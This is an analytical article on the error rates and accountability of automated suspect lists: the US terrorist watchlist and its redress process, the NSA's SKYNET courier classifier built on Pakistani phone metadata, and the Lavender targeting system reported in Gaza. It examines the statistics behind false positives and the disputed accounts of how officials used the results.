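| 388 redress complaints, closed between January 2005 and February 2007 | 13% came from people who were not on the list; 20% led to a removal |
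| Watchlist records connected to redress complaints | 45% were inaccurate, incomplete, out of date or wrongly included |

If the 105 records were a random sample, the true error rate was probably between 29% and 48%. An error could be a wrong detail about a real suspect, so this rate is not the share of innocent people on the list.

Separate errors like Kelley's probably don't explain a cut of more than 37,000 records from the No Fly List. It seems more likely that agencies had been using the list too freely and that the review applied a stricter test to everyone on it. Some of the people removed from the No Fly List may have moved to the Selectee List instead of leaving the watchlist.

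In 2009 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI had kept about 24,000 people on the watchlist based on outdated or irrelevant information. These entries could remain because agents who closed a case did not reliably ask for the person's removal.

More recent audits deal with procedures and give no error rate for the whole list. In March 2025 GAO made 24 recommendations to seven agencies. Each agency agreed with those addressed to it, but together they had carried out only one by August. GAO recommended that the National Counterterrorism Center review its nominations of Americans every year, and that the screening centre monitor whether its own regular reviews of Americans on the list happened on time.

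### The phone call after a police stop

When a police officer looks up a driver and the computer finds a possible match, it displays advice to phone the screening centre, where an analyst works out whether the driver is the person on the list. This call is the main protection against a false match at the roadside. In January 2026, GAO reported that in 12 of its 26 interviews with state and local law enforcement, officials said officers did not always call when they should. In nine, officials believed that they did. GAO chose the four states it studied partly because they report many encounters, so these numbers are not national rates.

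Some officers did not know what the list was for, and others missed the alert among everything else on the screen. GAO warned that a poorly informed officer might wrongly arrest someone on the list or overlook the match.

Missing calls also make it harder to know how often the matching fails. The centre used to sample alerts to check whether a call had followed, but it closed the unit that did this around 2020. It doesn't want a call about every doubtful match, because that would overwhelm its staff. So an officer who can see that the driver is the wrong person may end the stop without calling, and then nobody counts the false match.

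### What redress reveals to applicants

Travellers who think the list has caused them trouble can apply to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP), which replaced an earlier procedure in 2007. Ibrahim used the earlier procedure and, after about a year, received a letter stating that officials had modified the records where a correction was warranted. She could not tell from the letter whether she had been on a list or whether anyone had found a mistake.

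The court also found that the screening centre's redress unit reviewed such complaints by reading the existing records and sometimes asking the nominating agency for new information. The unit did no new fieldwork, so an error in the original file could easily go uncorrected.

Americans and permanent residents sent DHS TRIP roughly 20,000 inquiries between December 2021 and September 2023. GAO found that only 289 concerned the watchlist, and many of the others came from people whom airport staff had picked at random. Of the 289 applicants, 21 were not on the list. Of the other 268, 88 came off it and nine moved to a less restrictive part.

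So a third of the listed people who applied came off the list. This does not show that a third of all entries were wrong, because people with a good case may be more likely to apply, and some of those removed had probably belonged on the list until their circumstances changed. But officials could presumably have found most of these 88 entries without waiting for someone to complain.

Lawsuits have made the process a little more transparent. In Latif v. Holder (2014), a federal judge in Oregon ruled that DHS TRIP was unconstitutional for people on the No Fly List, because it didn't tell them that they were on the list or why. Since 2015, US citizens and permanent residents who have been denied boarding because of the list can learn that they are on it and, where the government thinks it possible, why. They can then submit evidence, and the head of the TSA makes the final decision. Nine people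 asked for such information in the period GAO studied. The government moved one to a less restrictive list, and the other eight were still waiting when the period ended.

People on the other parts of the list still get no confirmation that they are on it. In 2019 a judge in Virginia held that the whole watchlist violated the rights of a group of American citizens, but an appeals court reversed his decision in 2021. The appeals court considered delays at airports and borders too small a burden to require more safeguards.

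The government can also take someone off the list during a lawsuit and then argue that the case is moot. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, says that FBI agents told him during a trip to Sudan that he was on the No Fly List, and offered to help him get off it if he informed on his mosque in Oregon. He sued in 2013. In 2016 the government removed him without giving a reason, and it later promised not to relist him based on the information it had then. In FBI v. Fikre (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let the case continue because the promise did not rule out relisting him if he did similar things again, such as attending a particular mosque. Officials had relisted Ibrahim twice, which suggests that the worry was realistic. The Court did not decide whether the FBI had been wrong to list Fikre, and it did not order the government to explain itself.

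### Secrecy and the low threshold

The government justifies secrecy by arguing that suspects who knew they were on the list could change their behaviour, destroy evidence or work out who had informed on them. Alsup largely accepted this. He thought that telling people before listing them would help terrorists, and that people listed should have a remedy only once the list had harmed them.

Officials defend the low threshold on the grounds that missing an attacker could lead to hundreds of deaths, while a false match may delay a traveller for an hour of questioning. In 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab's father warned the US embassy in Nigeria about his son, but no agency put the son on the No Fly List. On Christmas Day Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit.

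Critics reply that a mistaken listing often does more harm than an hour's delay, as it did to Ibrahim. They also doubt that the 2009 case justifies a lower threshold. The government already had the father's warning and failed to use it, and every weakly supported name gives analysts more to check. The risk of missing an attacker is also a much stronger reason to add people to the list than to keep them on it. An agency could list someone quickly on thin evidence and still be required to return to the source within a year and show that the suspicion holds, without revealing anything to the suspect.

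The person on the list may also be the only one who knows that a fact in the file is wrong. Alsup suggested two possible compromises for cases harder than Ibrahim's. The government could give the person a general summary of the evidence, or agents could ask about the points that worried them without disclosing how they knew. He was not sure that even these compromises would be safe.

The secret in Ibrahim's case was a form that had been filled out incorrectly, so there was no source to protect. She sued in January 2006, and the government fought her for almost eight years before conceding the error. In October 2020 the two sides were still in court over her lawyers' fees.

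## SKYNET: finding couriers from phone records

With SKYNET, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, searched phone records from Pakistan for people who travelled and used their phones like al-Qaeda couriers. The agency was trying to find suspects nobody had yet named, whereas every entry on the American watchlist starts with an official who suspects somebody. According to the agency's own test results, a search wide enough to find half of the couriers would also have flagged thousands of other people.

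The NSA had a good reason to look for couriers. According to The Intercept (2015), the CIA found Osama bin Laden's hiding place by tracking one through his calling patterns. Nearly all public knowledge of SKYNET comes from two slide presentations that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept published. The more detailed one, the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), dates from 5 June 2012 and describes an experiment. Its terse slides omit a few details that matter for judging the results.

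### What the system measured

The NSA scanned about 55 million "selectors", its word for identifiers such as a phone number or a SIM card. They were all the selectors it had seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. SKYNET's courier search compared behaviour and ignored links between people, so it could flag someone who had never been in touch with a suspect. An analyst would normally start from a suspect's phone and work outwards through the people he called.

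The analysts used metadata, which records when and where a phone was in use and which other phones it contacted, but not the content of the calls. They calculated 80 features for each identifier from these records. The slides name only a few, such as the number of cell towers a phone used and the average number of calls it received per day. The known couriers' phones used more towers than typical Pakistani phones, because couriers travel more.

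The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) contains a second set of slides, on the wider programme. The slides list patterns analysts could search for, including trips from Peshawar to Lahore and back within a month, overnight stays, visits to airports, phones that only received calls, and frequent changes of SIM card or handset. Most of this behaviour has ordinary explanations. For example, people change SIM cards to get a cheaper tariff and switch off their phones to save the battery.

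### A test with seven couriers

The analysts had seven identifiers that they believed belonged to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. Each was a phone number paired with a SIM card, so there may have been fewer than seven people. For comparison, they drew 100,000 identifiers at random and assumed that none belonged to a courier. This was fairly safe, because if there were 100 couriers among the 55 million, a sample of that size would usually contain none.

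The first method averaged the couriers' features and scored every other phone by how close it was to that average. When the threshold was set to catch half of the couriers, the method also flagged 20% of the random identifiers, or 43% with a narrower set of features. Choosing phones at random would flag 50% of them to catch the same share of couriers, so the narrower version was barely better than chance. Earlier experiments had looked more promising, but performance became much worse once the comparison group contained only phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan. This suggests that part of the earlier success came from using a comparison group that was easier to distinguish from the couriers.

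The second method, a random forest, did far better. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone has used more than a certain number of towers. A random forest builds many trees, each from a random portion of the examples and with a random choice of features at each step, and combines their results into a score. It can pick up combinations that an average would miss, such as frequent travel with few calls, which may be rare together even though each is common.

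The analysts tested the forest by training it on six of the seven couriers and a large number of random identifiers, then checking how highly it scored the seventh courier. They did this seven times, leaving out a different courier each time. At the threshold that missed half of the couriers, the false alarm rate was 0.18%, or about 180 of the 100,000 random identifiers. After the analysts added more training examples, the rate fell to 0.008%, or about eight identifiers.

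With only seven couriers, the threshold that gives a 50% miss rate depends on where one or two of them ranked. Replacing the middle courier with another could have made the false alarm rate many times higher or lower. Even if the seven had been a random sample of all couriers, catching four would be consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 18% to 90%. The sample was not random, because it included only couriers the agency had identified, and more careful couriers may have behaved differently.

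Another of the agency's measures, the mean reciprocal rank, got worse when the analysts added the extra examples, falling from 1/9.9 to 1/14. This measure is the average of one divided by each courier's position in the ranking, so higher is better. The added data apparently raised the middle courier's rank but lowered that of one or more couriers near the top, so it is hard to say how much the model improved.

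### From a rate to a number of people

If the measured rates held for all 55 million identifiers, the 0.18% rate would produce 99,000 false positives and the 0.008% rate would produce 4,400. These are counts of identifiers, so someone with two SIM cards could appear twice.

No public source gives the base rate, the share of identifiers that belong to couriers. If there are 100 couriers, a system with a 50% miss rate catches 50 of them. At the lower false alarm rate it also flags 4,400 others, so about 1% of the flags are correct. The table shows how this share, called precision, changes with the assumed number of couriers.

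| Assumed couriers | Couriers caught | Precision at 0.18% (99,000 false positives) | Precision at 0.008% (4,400 false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |

For even half of the flags to be correct at the lower rate, there would have to be about 8,800 couriers.

*Forecasting in Light of Big Data* (Hosni and Vulpiani, 2017) notes that a false positive rate of 0.008% would be exceptionally good for a spam filter. In mass screening, however, even a low error rate can produce many false positives. According to *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), the EU's screening of air passengers would produce 500,000 a year even if it were 99.9% accurate.

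A precision of 1% could still be very useful to an intelligence agency. If 100 of the 55 million identifiers belonged to couriers, one picked at random would have a one in 550,000 chance of being a courier's, compared with about one in 89 for a flagged identifier. Those odds would justify looking more closely at a flagged phone, but they would be a very poor reason to do anything that would harm its owner.

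The slides also give no sign that the NSA flagged everyone above the 50% threshold. The analysts ranked the 55 million identifiers and looked at the top 100 and the top 500, which caps the number of false positives at 500. The figure of 4,400 is instead roughly how far down the list they would have to go to reach half of the couriers. If the test results held, a search of the top 500 would probably miss most of the couriers.

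Some press reports confused the numbers. SiliconANGLE's *SKYNET, an AI system built by the NSA to locate terrorists* (2016) paired the 0.008% rate with 99,000 people, which is more than 22 times too many. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) correctly matched 99,000 with 0.18%, as did Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*

TechRaptor correctly applied the 0.18% false alarm rate to the 55 million, then withdrew the calculation after a reader objected. In its correction, TechRaptor claimed that a false positive rate applies to the people the system has flagged. But the NSA measured the rate as the share of random, supposedly innocent identifiers that the model flagged, so it should be multiplied by the whole scanned population. The share of flags that are wrong is a different figure, and would be about 99% if there were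 100 couriers. Nextgov and TechRaptor also list social media activity among the inputs, but the slides on the courier model describe only phone metadata.

### Labels from a keyword search

Seven examples are very few for training a classifier, so the analysts looked for more. They searched Anchory, a store of intelligence reports, for ones containing the word "courier" and the code S2I11, apparently the designation of an NSA office. They took the phone identifiers from these reports, removed any that were not mobile numbers, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns in a tracking tool. The model then learned from these identifiers as if they belonged to couriers.

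A phone number in a report about a courier might belong to the courier, his brother, a shop he called, or someone the report's author had considered and ruled out. The slides don't mention anyone reading the reports to find out which. So the label "courier" on these examples meant that a number had appeared in a report with that word and that an analyst had found the phone's movements interesting.

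The travel filter may have removed some of the brothers and shopkeepers, but it also made the labels partly circular, because travel was among the features the model used to recognise couriers. If analysts thought that couriers shuttled between Peshawar and Lahore, they would keep the phone numbers that showed this pattern, and the model would learn to associate it with couriers. A courier who rarely moved, or who left his phone at home, would be missing from the training examples.

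The fall from 0.18% to 0.008% is still informative. The analysts seem to have kept testing the model on the seven known couriers, and the middle-ranked one did rank higher against the random identifiers. But the agency may have found those seven because they travelled in the way its analysts expected. In that case, the improvement shows that the model got better at finding couriers of this kind, but not how well it would find others.

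### Counting people already under surveillance

The analysts couldn't test their results on all 55 million identifiers directly, because they didn't know who the couriers were. As a substitute they counted how many of the highest-scoring identifiers were "tasked", meaning that the agency already had them under surveillance. The NSA gives these results:

| Ranking | Tasked in the top 100 | Tasked in the top 500 |
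|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Random forest, known couriers only | 1 | 5 |
| Random forest, with the added examples | 6 | 21 |

Six is 46 times the number expected by chance, and a slide concludes from the 21 that the analysts were "on the right track".

The result is good evidence that the model had learned something about the people who interested the NSA, but much weaker evidence that it had found couriers. The chance figures imply that about one identifier in 780 was already under surveillance. If the same share applied to all 55 million, that would be about 70,000 identifiers, and very few of those can have belonged to couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. According to The Intercept, the tasked identifiers visible on one slide included supposed members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, but also officers of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone described only as a "Sikh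 Extremist".

The comparison may also have been circular. If analysts had put some phones under surveillance because of how they travelled, a model trained on travel would rank those phones highly. The known couriers and the Anchory identifiers were presumably under surveillance too, and it is unclear whether the analysts left them out of the count. If they did not, some of the six and the 21 were the model's training examples.

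The other 94 of the top 100 were not under surveillance. The presentation describes untasked identifiers with interesting travel patterns as a discovery, but they could equally be false positives. To find out, the analysts could have drawn 30 of them at random and investigated each using evidence other than phone records. The slides report no such check. (They do call the findings preliminary and say that much remains to be done, so the authors may have planned one.)

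### Who else travels like a courier

A false positive rate of 0.008% is an average, and the errors are very unlikely to fall evenly on the population. Someone who works in one village and phones the same five relatives has almost no chance of a high score, while a lorry driver, trader or aid worker who regularly travels from Peshawar to Lahore has a much higher chance.

Suppose 50,000 of the identifiers belong to people who travel this way for ordinary reasons, and all 4,400 false positives are among them. Their false positive rate is then 8.8%, about 1,100 times the average, while everyone else's is zero. A random sample of 100,000 identifiers would include only about 91 of these travellers. A test on that sample would mostly measure how well the model can tell couriers from people who stay at home, which is easier than telling them from other travellers.

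These errors all arise because some people's working lives resemble a courier's, so the errors would tend to persist. A driver who scores highly in June will probably do so again in July because he still has the same route. A second model trained on the same features would probably flag him too. If a flood closed a main road, thousands of people might change their travel patterns in the same week, and some of them might then match the courier profile more closely.

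Journalists who cover militant groups are especially likely to be flagged. about:intel's *Will AI solve the "information overload" challenge for intelligence agencies?* points out that, like couriers, they travel more than most Pakistanis and are careful about how they communicate. It argues that flagging a journalist was therefore not a result of inaccuracy in the algorithm. This is fair in the sense that the model was meant to find people who behave like couriers, and the journalist did. But the agency wanted to find actual couriers, so a journalist flagged for similar behaviour is still a false positive.

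### Ahmad Zaidan

The June 2012 presentation includes such a reporter. One slide identifies the highest-scoring phone that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore as "PROB" Ahmad Zaidan's, presumably meaning that it was probably his. Zaidan was Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. The slide names his employer and calls him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. Hosni and Vulpiani write that SKYNET gave him the highest probability of being an al-Qaeda courier, but the slide ranks his phone first only among those that had visited the two cities.

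Zaidan had interviewed bin Laden several times and received recordings from him for broadcast. He told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. Letters found in bin Laden's house suggest that al-Qaeda treated Zaidan as a journalist. In one from 2010, bin Laden asked his deputies to get Zaidan's questions for a documentary, and in another he worried that Zaidan might be tracked without knowing it. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *CPJ troubled by report US spied on Al-Jazeera journalist in Pakistan* (2015) objected that the NSA seemed to have mistaken normal reporting for evidence of terrorism.

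The Brotherhood label may have had some basis. In August 2025 Zaidan became media adviser to Syria's transitional president, and Jordan Daily reported that analysts saw the appointment as a possible opening to the Brotherhood, or at least to one of its former figures. No public evidence shows that he belonged to al-Qaeda or carried messages for it.

Officials seem to have labelled Zaidan a terrorist before SKYNET scored his phone, though people often cite him as someone the algorithm labelled. The slide shows a number from the classified database that feeds the American watchlist, so an official had probably already opened a file on him. The presentation doesn't give the reason.

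Zaidan's high score would confirm that the model worked only if it were independent of the file that already listed him as an al-Qaeda member. The analysts may have seen it as confirmation, but his meetings with al-Qaeda leaders could have led an official to open the file, and the travel those meetings required could have raised his score. Hosni and Vulpiani observe that he was certainly "linked" to al-Qaeda, as is anyone who interviews its leaders, and that a classifier probably cannot distinguish reporters from members using such data.

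### Patrick Ball's criticism

In February 2016 the technology site Ars Technica published an analysis of the slides, suggesting that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people. Its main expert was Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. He argued that there were too few known terrorists to train or test a model. He added that if the NSA had tested the model on the same records used to train it, the agency's assessment was "ridiculously optimistic", as quoted in Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet of the 'Terminator' Franchise*.

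Nextgov took this to mean that the agency had never tested the model on new data. The slides show that the analysts left each courier out of the training data before scoring that courier, so the objection is wrong for the couriers. It may be right for the 100,000 random identifiers, because the slides do not show whether the analysts had also trained the model on these, labelled "not a courier". If they had, the model would tend to give them low scores, and the true false alarm rate would be higher than 0.18% or 0.008%.

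Ball's other points seem right. He told SC Magazine that random forests are a good algorithm, but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate. A different algorithm would not have solved these problems, because the agency lacked confirmed couriers to train it on.

### Whether anyone died because of a score

Critics of the Ars Technica article replied that no published document shows that the United States killed anyone based on a SKYNET score alone. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt* describes one such rebuttal, by Martin Robbins in The Guardian, and considers it much more likely that such analysis was one of several sources behind a strike. The second set of slides supports this, since it treats the courier model as one input among many and has a "human in the loop" to evaluate and prioritise the travel reports.

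Critics often quote Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, who said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". He was not describing SKYNET in particular, and metadata can also mean the location of a phone whose owner analysts have already identified by other means. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about how it used SKYNET's results.

Zaidan sued the government, arguing that his SKYNET listing had put him on the list of people it intended to kill. In *Zaidan v. Trump* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed his claim as speculation because he had not alleged that even one person on the SKYNET list had been the target of a drone strike. The court ruled before either side had produced evidence, so the decision doesn't establish how the agency used the scores. The case shows how hard it is to get redress in such cases,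 since a person would need to know about secret strike decisions before a court would let him ask about them.

Even as one source among several, a score could help determine whose phone analysts examined next, and so affect who died. Its effect would depend on how much weight analysts gave it and whether their other evidence came from sources other than the phone. Just Security warns that heavy reliance on metadata could turn association with a suspect network into grounds for attack, although under the laws of war membership in such a network does not by itself make someone a lawful target. Even a correct score would have shown only that a phone had moved and made calls like a courier's, which does not establish membership.

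## Lavender: listing suspected militants in Gaza

It is unknown whether a SKYNET score ever led to a killing. In Gaza, however, Israeli intelligence officers say they used scores from a system called Lavender to choose people to kill, and that the air force then bombed those people in their homes. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation in +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, is based on interviews with six such officers who served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They spoke anonymously, and the Israeli military disputes most of their account.

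### From a score to an air strike

In earlier wars, the officers said, the military bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and intelligence staff first had to build a case against each one. After 7 October it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever his rank. An officer whom Abraham calls B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members and didn't know who they were. According to the officers, Lavender filled the gap in this way:

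1. The military gave the software data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group, and the software learned which characteristics they shared.
2. The software gave almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants.
3. Officers set a threshold, and people who scored above it became potential targets. At its peak the list held about 37,000 names.
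4. An officer checked that the person was a man, which took about 20 seconds.
5. Officers entered the names into tracking programs, one of them called "Where's Daddy?", which sent an alert when a listed person came home. If the estimated number of civilian deaths was within the limit, the air force could bomb the house.

Some of these details come from only one or two people:

| Claim | Anonymous source |
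|---|---|
| The list reached about 37,000 people | Four officers |
| A sample check found 90% accuracy | An unstated number of officers, including B. |
| Officers checked only that the target was male | An unstated number of officers, including B. |
| Officers lowered the threshold when they ran short of targets | B. |
| The training data included civil defence workers | One person who had worked with the team that trained Lavender |
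| A strike on a junior militant could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians | Two officers, one for each figure |

The officers' dates are also hard to reconcile. Some said the military approved automatic use of the list about two weeks into the war. But an officer called E. said the military mass-bombed junior militants only in the first week or two, then stopped, mainly to save bombs. Another said tens of thousands of names went into the tracking programs a few weeks later. It is therefore unclear how many of the 37,000 the military attacked. It can't have killed them all in the early weeks, because Gaza's health ministry counted about 15,000 dead in the first six weeks, including women and children.

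Footage of a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, obtained by Abraham, provides evidence that does not depend on the six officers. The speaker, "Colonel Yoav", ran the data science and AI centre of the intelligence unit 8200. He described a machine that rates people by their similarity to known militants, and said that his unit had used it in May 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people made the final decisions.

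### A target list or a database

+972 shared the officers' accounts with The Guardian (Fortune, 2024). The Israeli military (IDF) told the newspaper that Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups. The military said the database was not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack, and that analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal definition. It also denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one.

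That last denial is hard to reconcile with the colonel's lecture. The rest of the reply could be technically true even if the officers are right, because a database can hold a score next to each name, and a name may become a target only when an officer approves it. The important question is how much the officer had to do before approving it. The military cites its directives, while the officers describe a few weeks when they were, in effect, supposed to treat a listing as an order. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

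The argument resumed in September 2026, when *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) introduced the pair's documentary of the same name. They had interviewed 24 soldiers, mostly intelligence officers, over three years. The film does not independently confirm the 2024 article, because Abraham worked on both and had already published some of the soldiers' testimony in his articles.

The IDF objected that nobody could verify whether the anonymous witnesses had served in the military. According to i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026), a military official said that targeting has seven stages and that the interviewees had all worked in the first. i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026) reports that a longer rebuttal on 1 October criticised the film for citing no directives or records and giving no dates or places for the strikes. This objection is fair. The 2024 article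 does give names and dates for strikes on several senior commanders, but these details do little to help readers check how officers treated junior suspects.

The point about the seven stages is weaker as a defence against misclassification. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* describes air force and legal officials taking part in decisions, and missiles redirected after launch because civilians appeared. These safeguards protect bystanders, but they would not reveal that the man in the house was a fireman unless someone at a later stage also re-examined who he was.

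The IDF named Lavender in its October rebuttal, calling it "a database that assists intelligence analysts" and saying that AI had never "independently selected targets" (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*). This wording is compatible with software that proposes people for an officer to approve, which the 2024 reply seemed to rule out. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims unless the military gives them access to its systems.

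### What "Hamas operative" meant in the training data

Hamas governed Gaza and also fought Israel, so it employed police officers, clerks and rescue workers. The person who had worked with Lavender's data science team told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training examples included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants.

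In its reply to The Guardian, the military defined a lawful target more narrowly, as a member of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or someone who takes a direct part in hostilities. Some police officers may have met that definition, but a job at the ministry was not enough.

When a label is loose, the model learns from the people wrongly given it, so the error spreads to others who behave like them. Suppose the training set has 1,000 "operatives", of whom 200 are actually civil defence workers. After an explosion, 60% of the civil defence workers make a burst of calls to the same group of colleagues, while only 1% of militants and 1% of the general population do so. With correct labels, this pattern would not help the model find militants. With the loose label, 128 of the 1,000 examples show it, so it appears nearly 13 times as common among "operatives" as in the population.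 The model will then raise the score of anyone who makes such calls, which might include ambulance crews and the engineers who repair water mains.

This can happen without anyone deciding to target ambulance crews. The data scientist similarly said that including these employees made Lavender more likely to select civilians when the military applied it to the whole population.

The computer scientist Rainer Rehak describes the method as positive-unlabelled learning in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). A model of this kind learns from a few confirmed cases and many people whose status is unknown. Its training data include no confirmed civilians, such as rescue workers, whose calls it could learn to treat as innocent, so its accuracy depends heavily on whether the confirmed cases were labelled correctly. Rehak and the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock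 published a paper on Lavender in June 2026, arguing that the use of such software leads to systematic violations of international law. Much of their description of the system relies on the journalists' findings, so the paper does not independently confirm the officers' account.

### How a sample of several hundred licensed the whole list

About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names that Lavender had selected and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The military then let officers act on the list without examining the intelligence behind each entry.

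This was a better test than any in the SKYNET slides, and it measures the average fairly well. If 30 names in a random sample of 300 are wrong, the share for the whole list is probably between 7% and 13%. On a list of 37,000, that would be roughly 2,500 to 5,000 people. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy West Point, likewise infers that thousands of civilians may have been misidentified. (It treats 37,000 as a minimum, although B. gave the number as a peak.)

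The reported figures imply that Lavender wrongly listed about 0.16% of the people in Gaza who were not militants. That is close to the 0.18% from one SKYNET test, but Lavender's list would have been far more accurate because militants are a much larger share of Gaza's population than al-Qaeda couriers are of Pakistan's.

But officers applied the 90% average to each person. One told Abraham that even if they didn't know whether the machine was right about someone, "you know that statistically it's fine". That would be reasonable if the errors were scattered at random over the list, but the average overstates the accuracy for everyone in a group where errors are concentrated.

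Suppose 3,700 of the 37,000 people listed are not militants, including all 1,850 civil defence workers on the list. The workers then account for half of the errors, and the error rate among everyone else is only about 5%. A random sample of 300 would contain about 30 errors, about 15 of them civil defence workers. Staff who only counted errors would record the 30 and approve the list, even though every civil defence worker on it was there by mistake. They might notice the pattern if they sorted the errors by occupation. Smaller groups are easy to miss entirely, since a sample of 300 has about a 44% chance of including nobody from a group of 100.

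The 90% figure may also be too high. Affiliation with Hamas is broader than membership of its military wing, and checkers who used the same loose definition as the training data would have counted a ministry clerk as a correctly identified militant. If they relied on the same phone records as the software, they would also have repeated any mistake about whose phone it was. Nobody outside the military seems to know what evidence the checkers used.

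### Lowering the threshold to find more targets

The sample could only measure the list as it stood when staff drew the sample. According to B., the list kept changing because officers lowered the score threshold for attacks on days when they had run out of people who met it. "They really shouted at us," he said of the demand for more targets. At times the military also defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the machine then flagged police and civil defence personnel.

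A hypothetical list shows what a lower threshold does to the error rate:

| Part of the list | Names | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of 80 or more, covered by the sample check | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| Scores from 70 to 79, added later | 10,000 | 4,000 | 40% |
| Whole list | 30,000 | 6,000 | 20% |

An officer who still relies on the sample check will believe that 10% of the names are wrong, when the true figure for the longer list is 20%. On a day when the military has already attacked the high scorers it could find, nearly all the targets come from the added names, so about 40% of them are wrong.

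The added errors are also likely to resemble one another. People with similar jobs and calling habits get similar scores, so a whole occupation can score just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold by a few points would then add many of its members at once. This would fit B.'s recollection that police and civil defence workers appeared when the military defined operatives more broadly.

Other evidence makes the pressure for targets plausible. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported strikes on 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there had not been 5,000. Halevi answered that the military did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November the military said it had attacked 15,000. These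 totals are for targets in general, so they don't show how officers set Lavender's threshold.

Officers could also widen the attacks by adding people to the tracking system. One told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. In retrospect, he thought this was a serious decision for someone at his level to make.

### Phones, names and the check for men

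According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose because a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Lavender then listed the new user as a suspected militant, and the military could bomb him at home with his family. Other officers mentioned residents who had the same name and nickname as a militant. Shared names also cause false matches on the American watchlist, but people affected there can apply for redress.

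War makes these mistakes more common for the whole population at once. One officer said that Palestinians changed phones "all the time" during the fighting, as they lost them or lent them to relatives. War may also have made some signs of militancy less reliable. A book by the commander of Unit 8200 describes a similar "target machine" and suggests raising a person's score for frequent changes of phone or address. Nobody has shown that Lavender used these features, but if it did, it would have rated hundreds of thousands of displaced civilians as more suspicious in the same weeks. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

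The short human check could catch only some of these mistakes. Officers assumed that the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad had no women, so they took a woman's voice on the phone as a sign that the software was wrong. This check would catch a phone that a militant had given to his wife, but it would miss one he had given to his brother and pass every male police officer and rescue worker. B. said that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At 20 seconds a name, one person could have checked all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

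Even so, he defended the statistical approach, saying he trusted it more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Another officer argued that there was no time in war to build a case against every junior militant. Grieving soldiers may have chosen worse targets, but the military could have kept its earlier policy of not bombing junior militants at home, which didn't require such a list.

### Errors in the list and deaths in the houses

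Misclassification probably did not cause most of the civilian deaths in these strikes. An officer called A. gave the example of a house with one Hamas member and ten civilians. If 100 strikes on such houses kill everyone inside, and ten of the targets are not militants, 90 militants and 1,010 civilians die. A perfect list would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and save 110 of those civilians, but the other 900 would still die.

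According to Screen Daily, Abraham similarly says that the killing of civilians was calculated and that mistakes are not the issue, though the film reports that the military considered a "15% error rate" acceptable. Internazionale's *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (2026) reports Israel's position that its forces try hard to spare civilians and that Hamas hides behind them as human shields, which Hamas denies. The military also says its directives never automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk.

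The list still affected the number of deaths, because officers could not have attacked thousands of junior suspects at home without a quick way to name them. Ben Daniel argues that when officers approve thousands of targets, their approval of each strike reveals little about the total harm.

An August 2025 investigation is sometimes relevant to this debate but does not measure Lavender's accuracy. +972, Local Call and The Guardian reported that a classified military intelligence database named 8,900 fighters among the dead by May of that year. Common Dreams' *Classified IDF Intel Reveals 83% of Palestinians Killed in Gaza Are Civilians* (2025) reports that this implied 83% of the Palestinians killed were civilians. That percentage may be too high because the calculation treats everyone the database did not name as a civilian. It also combines bystanders with people attacked by mistake.

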